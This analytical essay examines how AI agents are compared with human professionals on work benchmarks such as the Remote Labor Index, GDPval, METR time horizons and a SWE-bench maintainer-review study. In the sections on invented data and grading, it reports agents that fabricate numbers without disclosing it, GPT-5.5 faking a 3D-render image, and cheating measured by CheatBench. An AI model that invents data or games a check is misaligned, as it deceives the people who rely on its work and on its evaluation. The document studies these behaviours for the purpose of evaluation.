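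The results in *AppSci-Bench* are much closer. Two people did each of its seven agent-building tasks for a simulated client, with help from Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also ran on Opus 4.8, so the test compares the same model with and without a person directing it.

| What the finished product does | Two people's scores | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks supplier invoices | 99%, 99% | 72% |
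| Records customer calls | 45%, 74% | 64% |
| Reviews documents for compliance | 43%, 66% | 35% |
| Makes slides | 43%, 64% | 70% |
| Handles airline bookings | 56%, 68% | 61% |
| Answers questions about customer records | 51%, 70% | 65% |
| Helps bank customers | 9%, 21% | 9% |

Across the seven tasks, people averaged 58% and the agent averaged 54%. The two people on each task differed by 17 points on average, about four times the gap between people and the agent. On three of the tasks, the agent scored between the two people. With so few participants, a different pair of volunteers could easily have reversed the overall result.

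People drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated client held back, while Opus 4.8 drew out 59%. This may be part of what a person adds to an assistant, although among models of similar strength, uncovering more requirements was only weakly associated with better builds.

The agent's averages come from three builds that the paper describes as successful. If that means the researchers left out unusable builds, the selection this time favors the agent and makes its shortfall look smaller than it is. The paper's main ranking of models, by contrast, counts a failed build as zero.

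### Accountants

The most useful comparison for the accounting firm would be between agents and accountants. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. From this they conclude that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would".

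That conclusion rests on the assumption that a professional would meet every criterion, a baseline of 100%. More than 40 accounting professionals, with a median of 11 years of experience, wrote and solved the tasks. Their solutions are good evidence that the tasks are possible, which is useful because for 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution on any run. But because the professionals solved tasks they had written themselves, their results can't show how often another accountant would succeed.

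Mercor, the company behind the test, published a human comparison in October 2026, Aden Barton's *Human baselines for benchmarks: AI now outperforms junior accountants*. Barres and colleagues cite it as evidence that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks. Its conclusion is compatible with a score of 56%. Suppose junior accountants met 45% of the criteria in a test like the July one. A model that met 56% would beat them but still fall well short of the standard set by accountants with 11 years of experience. The October finding is more relevant to a firm that mainly hires trainees than to one whose bookkeeper has closed the same clients' accounts for a decade.

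Mercor also has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It sells training and evaluation data to AI developers, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, including experts who teach AI models to do their own kind of work. The corresponding author of the simulated-office study works there too, and Barton is a co-author. It isn't obvious which result would suit Mercor best. It could sell more expert data if agents do poorly, but the developers who buy that data would be happier if agents do well, and Mercor could use either result to promote the value of paying people to take the test. Outsiders can check the simulated office more easily than the July accounting test, because all 100 of its tasks are public, while Mercor keeps the main accounting tasks private.

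### How METR uses human attempts

METR uses people mainly to measure how long tasks take, because it needs those times to calculate an agent's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, added tasks and new testing software. Most of its estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 groups of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR bases a task's length on human attempts where it has them and estimates the length otherwise.

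As a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, some people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR discards those attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two attempts is the square root of their product. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

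Here *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the agent's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish it, in two hours and four hours, and the other two are still working at the eight-hour limit. METR's method gives the task a length of √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. If the failed attempts counted as eight hours each, the length would be (2 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/4), or 4.8 hours, which is 1.7 times as long. If every task's length grew by that factor, every agent's horizon would grow by the same factor.

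The correction for discarded failures would be much larger for long tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, compared with 51% at the longer ones. Discarding failures therefore probably understates the time horizons of the strongest agents the most. But not every failure means that a task is long, since a tester who gives up after ten minutes may have quit because of the pay.

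An agent's time horizon doesn't take into account how often people fail. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that took successful people about four hours, but people who attempt those tasks may succeed more or less often than that. METR has played down its human success rates because the people it tested had weak incentives, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%.

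Horizons based on human success rates are too unstable to plan around, as the swing from 840,000 years to 36 minutes showed. But according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the change of assumption behind that swing moves the estimated date at which agents match people only from early 2026 to late 2026. Agents have improved so quickly that even a large error in the human success rate makes little difference to the date.

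METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Results from the simulated office suggest that people do too. The average agent scored 21 points lower on organizational checks, excluding discretion, than on technical checks, and people scored 16 points lower. Messy work would make an agent look weaker relative to people only to the extent that it hurt the agent's performance more than theirs.

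### Conditions that raise or lower the human score

These studies differ in so many ways that their human scores can't be averaged into one figure for how well people do.

| Study | People | What probably lowered the human score | What probably raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | 54 professionals | Fast clock, unfamiliar company and software | Practice days, pay for checks met, AI help on most days |
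| Li and colleagues | 3 researchers | Unfamiliar projects | AI tools, a familiar kind of work |
| Cao and colleagues | 3 film students per task | Little professional experience | Normal editing software, median of three |
| *AppSci-Bench* | 2 people per task | Four-hour limit | AI tools |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Paid testers | Weak incentives on long tasks, eight-hour limit | Bonuses for speed or success |

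AI help is the only one of these conditions whose effect anyone measured, and it made a difference of 20 points in the simulated office. The effects of the others are a matter of judgment, and whether a condition is a flaw or a strength depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, normal editing software gives film students an advantage over agents that have to edit video by writing commands, but a studio deciding whether to hire an editor or use an agent should let the editor use that software.

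The choice of people similarly affects the human score. Hand-picked experts raise it, which is appropriate if the agent would replace experts. The professionals in the simulated office had years of experience, but the researchers deliberately chose tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. Their experience may therefore have helped them less than it would at work, where a bookkeeper, for example, knows which clients send receipts late.

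How developers choose tasks also affects people's and agents' scores differently. Most developers remove tasks that nobody could solve, which raises both groups' scores. In the simulated office, the researchers used a task only if it had a reference workday that passed every check. But they also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, and they did not require that any person had failed them.

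The second kind of filter can make people look better than an agent that is equally good. Suppose a person and an agent each succeed at 70 of 100 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer keeps only the 30 tasks that the agent failed, the person will succeed at about 21 of them and the agent, if it is consistent, at none. The filter in the simulated office was much milder, since it kept a task if any of the four models failed it even once, and Astra 6.2 was not one of those models. It still gave people an advantage over the models used for the selection, so it can't explain why the participants did worse than most of the agents.

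## Agents compared with finished professional work

Paying people to take an agent's test is expensive, so many developers use work that professionals have already finished. They give an agent the same job a professional did and ask graders to compare its result with the professional's, which is called the reference deliverable. The accounting firm could have the agent close last March's accounts again and the senior accountant compare each set with the bookkeeper's.

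Studies that compare agents with finished professional work don't measure how often people succeed. But the rule for passing implies a human success rate, which can range from about 50% to 100% depending on the rule.

### Work samples bought from freelancers

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known test of this kind in *Remote Labor Index*. They recruited 358 freelancers who had completed an average of 89 jobs on the marketplace Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. A typical sample included the instructions, input files and finished work. The jobs included 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, a browser game and furniture layouts for an apartment. Half of all the jobs had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half had cost more than $200.

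The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240. They dropped projects for reasons such as incomplete instructions or files that their grading software could not display. They also required that the freelancer's deliverable complete the project well enough for a reasonable client to accept it, so the human success rate is 100% by construction.

An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and three graders compare their work. The agent passes if a majority judge that its work satisfies the instructions as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it. If the freelancer left out something minor, the graders forgive the agent for a similar omission.

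The graders know which deliverable is the reference and are trained to look for mistakes common in AI work, which could make them harsher on agents. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because almost everything fails. Two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The audits are more convincing evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where the graders had wrongly failed an agent.

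About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and 18% had corrupted files. A more lenient grader would still have failed most of these.

### How the scores have risen

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which passed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of 240. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, which developed the test with the center, later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026.

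Some of the rise to 15.8% came from better working conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited the original runs to $30 per project. In July, the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models, and each agent had up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticized each draft and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 would probably have scored lower under the original conditions, but nobody has published that score.

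The measured failure rate also depends on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it passed about as many of the older agents' deliverables as people did. But it passed far too many of the newer agents' deliverables. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. Catching this requires opening the 3D file, which the AI judge could not do reliably.

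### The 97% failure rate

Press coverage and commentary restated the first score as a failure rate. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". Even Scale AI, the company behind Scale Labs, wrote of a "97.5% failure rate". The arithmetic is right, but the figure doesn't account for how often human freelancers fail. Readers will naturally compare it with freelancers who never fail, because the test includes no others.

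The university also wrote that the 2.5% was for "the easy stuff", because the test leaves out work that needs live contact with people, such as customer service. But the researchers also excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. An agent's success rate across the whole freelance market could therefore have been higher or lower than 2.5%.

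Failure rates from real freelance work give a rough idea of how much the missing human baseline matters. On vWorker, the software marketplace Jørgensen studied, 14% of all jobs failed, as did 38% of larger jobs with at least two bidders. These failure rates imply human success rates of 86% and 62%.

| Best agent | Success rate | Raw shortfall | Shortfall if people succeed 86% of the time | Shortfall if people succeed 62% of the time |
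|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 97.5 points | 83.5 points | 59.5 points |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 84.2 points | 70.2 points | 46.2 points |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 58.7 points | 44.7 points | 20.7 points |

Assuming a human success rate of 62% narrows the gap, but it stays large. Even at that rate, Manus succeeded only one twenty-fifth as often as people in October 2025, and no sensible client would have hired it for this work. The choice of human rate therefore made little practical difference. "Agents fail 97% of the time" described the comparison with freelancers poorly, but readers who concluded that agents were far behind were right.

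The choice of human success rate matters much more now. If the true rate is 62%, human failures account for 38 points of each agent's raw shortfall, which is 39% of the shortfall for Manus and 65% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 fails about four times as often as people if they succeed 86% of the time, but about one and a half times as often if they succeed 62% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that a real gap remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. That standard is also an assumed baseline unless someone checks how often employees meet it, but an employer would probably notice if its staff failed most of their tasks.

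### Why the borrowed rates fit badly

The vWorker jobs were software jobs from 2001 to 2012, while most of the Remote Labor Index is design, video, audio and architecture. Freelancers may disappoint clients more or less often in those fields than in software, and the vWorker data can't show which.

Price is a smaller problem. The average project in the index cost $633, compared with $146 on vWorker. Jørgensen found that a tenfold higher price nearly doubled the odds of failure, so this difference would raise a 14% failure rate to only about 20%. The 38% comes from jobs that cost more than $1,000, whereas half the projects in the index cost $200 or less. Judging by price alone, 86% is therefore the better guide to a typical project, which makes the larger shortfalls in the table more plausible than the smaller ones.

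The vWorker figures also include failures that the index mostly removes, such as jobs with hopeless instructions. The freelancers who sold samples were experienced, so equally experienced people given the same cleaned-up projects would probably fail less than 14% of the time by a client's standard. But the index's graders may be stricter than vWorker's clients, who counted as satisfied if they rated the work at least 4 out of 10. Work rated 4 would often lose to a good sample.

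The best solution would have been to hire a second freelancer for each project and grade the work against the first freelancer's, but nobody did this. For a random sample of 50 projects, it would cost about $32,000 at the original average price, plus the cost of grading. If the second freelancers passed 86% of the time, the estimate of their pass rate would be accurate to within about 10 points. The agents' deliverables cost far less, averaging $2.34 each in the original test, but the human baseline would be worth the money because it would show whether Fable 5.2 is 45 or 21 points behind people.

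A second freelancer's results would also show how the comparison changes with project size. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones, or slightly better. On vWorker, people failed more often on expensive jobs. If both patterns hold for the same projects, the gap in performance between agents and people is smallest on large projects, the opposite of what METR's time horizons would suggest.

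### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead hides from graders which deliverable is the professional's. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from a model and a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, versus 11 minutes in the Remote Labor Index.

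The blinding isn't perfect, because Claude tended to write in the first person, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Still, graders can't automatically favor the human's deliverable if they don't know for certain which one it is.

Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The best model in the October 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. An equally good human would also have scored below 100%, and you need to know that human score to interpret the model's.

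Let *w*, *t* and *l* be the shares of wins, ties and losses, so that *w* + *t* + *l* = 1. If the model is exactly as good as the professional, swapping the two deliverables makes no difference to the results, so the model must win as often as it loses. Then *w* = *l*, and the wins are half of whatever the ties leave over:

*w* = (1 − *t*)/2

Adding the ties gives the score at parity:

*w* + *t* = (1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2

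Parity is a win-or-tie rate of 55% if graders call 10% of comparisons a tie, and 65% if they call 30% a tie. A second professional as good as the first would get the parity rate, so it is the human success rate that GDPval implies.

At a tie rate of 10%, Opus 4.1 was 7.4 points short of parity. Assuming that people score 100% would put the shortfall at 52.4 points, and treating 50% as parity would put it at only 2.4. The second mistake is easier to make, because 50% looks like the obvious meaning of "as good as a professional".

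A model at parity with professionals scores 50% − *t*/2 if only wins count and 50% + *t*/2 if ties also count as wins, where *t* is the tie rate. Epoch AI publishes both measures for GDPval and shows the win rate by default. With a 20% tie rate, a model at parity would score 40% on the first measure and 60% on the second, so it could look well behind professionals or well ahead of them depending on the chart. Counting each tie as half a win keeps parity at 50% for any tie rate.

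The Remote Labor Index is also affected, since its success rate counts ties as passes. Suppose that 86% of freelancers do acceptable work, and that graders call 80% of comparisons between two acceptable deliverables a tie. If a second freelancer wins half of the remaining comparisons, their success rate would be 86% × (80% + 10%), or about 77%. At a tie rate of 50%, it would be about 65%. If the tie rate were 50% and only 62% of freelancers did acceptable work, it would be about 47%, which is close to Fable 5.2's 41.3%. The tie rate is probably high, because the graders' instructions emphasize whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and two different logos can both satisfy a client. But the rule for passing could still matter as much here as how often freelancers fail.

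### How much graders disagree, and how bad the losses are

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and calculate the agreement between two grades as

agreement = average of 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are two graders' scores for the same deliverable. A win and a loss count as no agreement, and a win and a tie as half. Two graders who guessed at random, with equal shares of wins and losses, would get (1 + *t*²)/2, or 52% at a 20% tie rate. The graders did clearly better than guessing, but they often disagreed about which work was better.

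Disagreement between graders pulls scores toward 50%. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently picks the better deliverable with probability *q*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 71% then means *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, so *q* is about 0.82. A model's win rate would range from 18% if its work was always worse than the professional's to 82% if it was always better.

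This makes weak models look better than they are and very strong ones look worse, but it barely affects models near parity. The effect on weak models is smaller than this calculation suggests, because graders agree more when the model's work is obviously poor. GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of 12.5%. Even a superhuman model may never score 100%, because some graders will keep preferring the professional's layout.

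A loss in GDPval is also a much milder failure than most in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's researchers asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | About 48% |
| Bad or catastrophic | About 29% |
| Better than the professional's after all | About 23% |

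About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 had a reported win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. By these ratings, 29% of losses were unfit for use, which makes at most about 18% of its deliverables unfit (61% × 29%). The same work could therefore have a failure rate of 61% or 18%, depending on whether failure means losing to an expert or producing something unusable.

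The researchers rated only GPT-5's losses this way, so the 18% has no human baseline, and readers will probably assume that the professionals' figure is 0%. Some of the professionals' deliverables lost because the model's was excellent, but others presumably lost because the professional had made a mistake.

The same assumption affects GDPval's estimates of time saved. In one scenario, a professional runs the model, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. With a human time *H* of 404 minutes, a review time *R* of 109 minutes, a model time *M* of about 4.5 minutes and a win rate *w* of 39%, the expected time is

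*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The professional working alone would take 404 minutes, or 1.12 times as long. But this compares reviewed AI work with human work that nobody reviews or has to redo, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. If someone also spent 109 minutes reviewing each human deliverable, the ratio would rise to 1.20. If one human deliverable in ten then had to be redone, it would rise to 1.24. The calculation also treats every loss as unusable, although about half of GPT-5's losses were acceptable. Both assumptions probably understate how useful the model was.

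Other parts of the design also favor the professionals. They wrote the tasks from their own work, so they knew the background. Other experts then reviewed each task several times and sent it back for improvements. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. A professional new to the task might have struggled too, but the researchers didn't test this.

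GDPval's published human grades are also more than a year old. More recent scores come from a variant called GDPval-AA, which rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. These scores show which model is better, but they can't show how a model compares with professionals unless professionals' work is rated on the same scale. The Remote Labor Index rates both on one scale, with the human score set at 1,000 and Manus rated at about 510.

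Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job. An agent could match professionals on GDPval's accounting tasks and still be a poor bookkeeper if it never asked a client about a missing invoice.

### Human code that maintainers had already accepted

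Graders would probably reject some finished human work if they judged it again without knowing that someone had already accepted it. METR tested this with code in a study published in March 2026.

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and succeeds if the patched software passes a set of automated tests. In real projects, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the software. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and had them review 296 patches by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human patches for the same problems, all of which the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers did not know which patches were human.

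They accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of 47. Under the usual design, all 47 would have counted as successes.

Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. If patches rated at least 80% count as passes, the human success rate rises from 68% to about 85%. Maintainers differ over style and final details, and those reviewing the old patches didn't have the automated checks they normally rely on. Some may have recognized a patch from their own project, though, which would have raised the acceptance rate.

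METR used the 68% to adjust the agents' results. On average, the share of AI patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the automated tests. But maintainers reject some good human work too, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68. It left the test scores alone, because every human patch had passed the tests. If *T* is the agents' average test score and *M* is the average share that maintainers accepted, then

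*T* − *M* = 34.9

*T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *M* × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so *M* is about 22.7% and *T* about 57.6%. Dividing *M* by 0.68 gives 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below the test score, *T*. Nearly a third of the original gap (10.7 of 34.9 points) was due to maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everyone.

The remaining 24.2 points are the gap between two ways of grading agents, not the shortfall of agents relative to people, which is larger. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests (22.7 ÷ 57.6), compared with 68% of the human patches, a difference of about 29 points. Assuming that maintainers accept all human patches would have put that difference at 61 points.

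The adjustment depends on 47 human patches, and METR's published margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted no more than 39% of human patches, which is well below the interval. The study is therefore good evidence that passing the tests overstated how often these agents wrote acceptable code, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the overstatement.

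Four maintainers is also a very small sample. The adjusted gap was 18 points for the project scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the study can't show whether pytest's code is harder for agents or its maintainer is stricter. An accounting firm with only one senior accountant to review work would also struggle to separate the difficulty of the work from the strictness of the reviewer.

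Agents also seem able to handle only shorter tasks when maintainers, rather than automated tests, judge their work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these figures rough because most of the tasks are short. It is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but it is not confident that agents have improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

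METR warns against treating the study as a fair comparison of people and agents. The agents submitted one version without reviewer feedback, while the 47 human patches were final versions, and developers usually revise their patches after feedback. People's first drafts would probably have done worse than 68%, and the agents might have fixed many of their rejected patches if a maintainer had told them what was wrong.

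## Severity, repeated runs and chances to correct mistakes

Two workers who fail equally often can differ greatly in value. One might make small mistakes and report them, while the other makes serious mistakes and hides them. Failure rates alone don't capture this difference, so comparing them can make an agent look better or worse relative to people than it is.

### Expected loss

A worker's expected loss is the average cost of their failures per job. If failures of type 1 occur with probability *p*₁ and cost *c*₁ each, and so on for the other types, then

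expected loss = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Suppose the accounting firm tries a new agent that gets 80 of 100 sets of accounts right, while the firm's bookkeeper gets 70 right. Most errors are slips, such as a mistyped receipt, and cost $50 each to fix. A serious error, such as a missed payroll tax payment, costs $2,000.

| | Slips | Serious errors | Failure rate | Expected loss per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
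| Bookkeeper | 28 | 2 | 30% | $54.00 |
| Agent | 15 | 5 | 20% | $107.50 |

The agent fails a third less often than the bookkeeper, but its expected loss is twice as high. With 20 failures in total, its expected loss would be lower than the bookkeeper's only if at most two were serious. The firm might still prefer the agent if it saved more than $53.50 per set in wages.

Expected loss is much harder to measure than a failure rate, because it depends mostly on rare events. The difference between two and five serious errors in 100 sets could easily be due to chance.

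The comparison also depends on how evaluators weigh severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying its probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They set severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violations count only four times as much as the mildest. In the firm's case, a serious error costs 40 times as much as a slip. If it counted only four times as much, the agent would do slightly better than the bookkeeper.

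Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They found that recent models rarely committed severe violations on simulated customer service tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They tested 15 models but no people, so the results can't show whether customer service staff make less severe mistakes. GDPval's researchers also didn't compare severity with a human baseline. They rated the severity of GPT-5's losses but not of the professionals'.

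### Invented data

Failures usually do more harm when nobody notices them. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* that agents sometimes hid their failures by inventing data. The study covered 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. The researchers compared 48 attempts by qualified freelancers hired through Upwork, three for each task, with 64 attempts by four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

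The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. At $2.39, an agent saves $22.40 per task, but the saving disappears if its mistakes cost that much more per task than a person's, or if someone has to spend half an hour checking its work.

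One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't say so. Another agent struggled to read the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. That may be harmless for public reports, but it wouldn't work for a bookkeeping client's bank statements, which aren't on the web.

A blank spreadsheet would have failed the task too, but a manager would have noticed it at once. Suppose a gap in the accounts costs $50 if the firm catches it and $2,000 if it doesn't. If reviewers catch every blank but only 80% of invented figures, a blank costs $50 and an invented figure costs 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $440 on average, even though both count equally toward the failure rate.

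Successes can differ in value too. Two of the three freelancers who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, although the instructions didn't require it. All the agents designed for laptops only.

The agents in this study used models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap in success rates is probably out of date. But newer models still produce deceptive work. GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D bathroom in the Remote Labor Index, and *CheatBench* (2026) found that cheating rates varied widely across nine agents. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

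People also invent data and conceal errors, but the available figures are hard to compare with an agent's. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either group fabricated anything. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined seven surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. A later survey of Dutch academics, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 8.3% had fabricated or falsified it.

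Failing to disclose errors seems to be much more common. In *Breaking the Silence*, a survey of nurses in Saudi Arabia, 18% said they disclosed medical errors to patients or their families, and 34.5% said they had disclosed them to another team of health professionals. A nurse who doesn't tell the patient may still tell a supervisor, so these figures don't show how many errors stayed secret.

The closest comparison for an accounting firm is *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, a decades-old survey of 409 audit staff at the eight largest accounting firms of the time. In the survey, 85% said they never, very rarely or rarely marked an audit step as complete too early, while the other 15% said they did so more often.

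These surveys mostly measure how many people have ever done something, while an agent's record measures failures per job. A bookkeeper who closes 1,200 sets of accounts a year and invents one figure would count as a fabricator in such a survey, but has a fabrication rate of less than 0.1% per set. People also probably underreport their own misconduct, so the human rate of fabrication per job is unknown for most work. I think a fair comparison requires evaluators to count invented data separately, because a plain failure rate favors whichever worker hides more failures.

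### Success once and success every time

An agent's success rate also doesn't show whether it would succeed again at the same task. Evaluators use two measures for this: success at least once in *k* runs, often written pass@*k*, and success in all *k* runs, written pass^*k*. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

success at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

success in all runs = *p*^*k*

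An agent with an 80% success rate would succeed at least once in three runs 99% of the time, and in all three 51% of the time. A single success is useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded. A firm with three different versions of a client's accounts, for example, still has to find the correct one.

Runs are rarely independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder than others. Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of simulated workdays on a single run in the study by Barres and colleagues. The formulas predict that it would pass 97% of workdays at least once in three runs and 32% all three times, but the actual figures were 84.0% and 50.0%. The agent tended to fail the same workdays repeatedly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, found a more extreme case, in which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on one type of task.

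Estimates of success in all runs can be very unreliable when they come from few trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses a standard formula for an agent that succeeds in *c* of *n* trials:

success in all *k* runs = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. For an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 1/45, or 2.2%. But if its true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero.

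Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores. An agent gets 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They ran each task five times and found low consistency across all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

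Researchers seldom measure human consistency in this way, partly because people remember a task they have already done. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people attempted each task, but the gap between their scores doesn't show how much either person's score would vary between attempts.

An agent's all-runs score therefore usually has no human counterpart, and comparing it with a single human attempt makes the agent look too weak. Suppose a bookkeeper succeeds 70% of the time and an agent 60%. If the agent's runs are independent, it succeeds all three times in only 22% of cases, which is 48 points below the bookkeeper's 70%. But the bookkeeper's own rate of succeeding all three times could be as low as 34%, if every set of accounts is equally hard. It would be 70% only if the bookkeeper always failed the same sets.

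### Questions, feedback and revision

Most tests evaluate an agent's first finished version, while people at work can ask questions, revise a draft or warn a client of a delay. All six of Jørgensen's software providers delivered work with major errors at first and then corrected them. METR's study of code reviews compared agents' single submissions with the final versions of human patches.

In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much one round of feedback helps agents. They took 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from Upwork, where the researchers work, and had expert freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each job. An agent counted as completing a job only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. After a failure, an expert explained what was wrong and the agent tried again.

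| Model | Completed on first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14 points |

Some failed jobs never got a second attempt, so the full gain could be larger. But the experts based their feedback on the same criteria they used for grading, so the feedback showed exactly which requirements the agents had missed. Real clients often give vaguer feedback. Upwork also earns its money from human freelancers, so it benefits from evidence that agents need human help.

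Yi and colleagues also give a formula for when a more successful but more expensive method pays off. The value of a completed job must exceed the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If feedback adds $10 to the average cost of a job and raises GPT-5's success rate by 14 percentage points, it pays off when a completed job is worth more than about $71. The formula assumes that a failed job has no value but does no harm, so it understates the value of feedback when failures are expensive.

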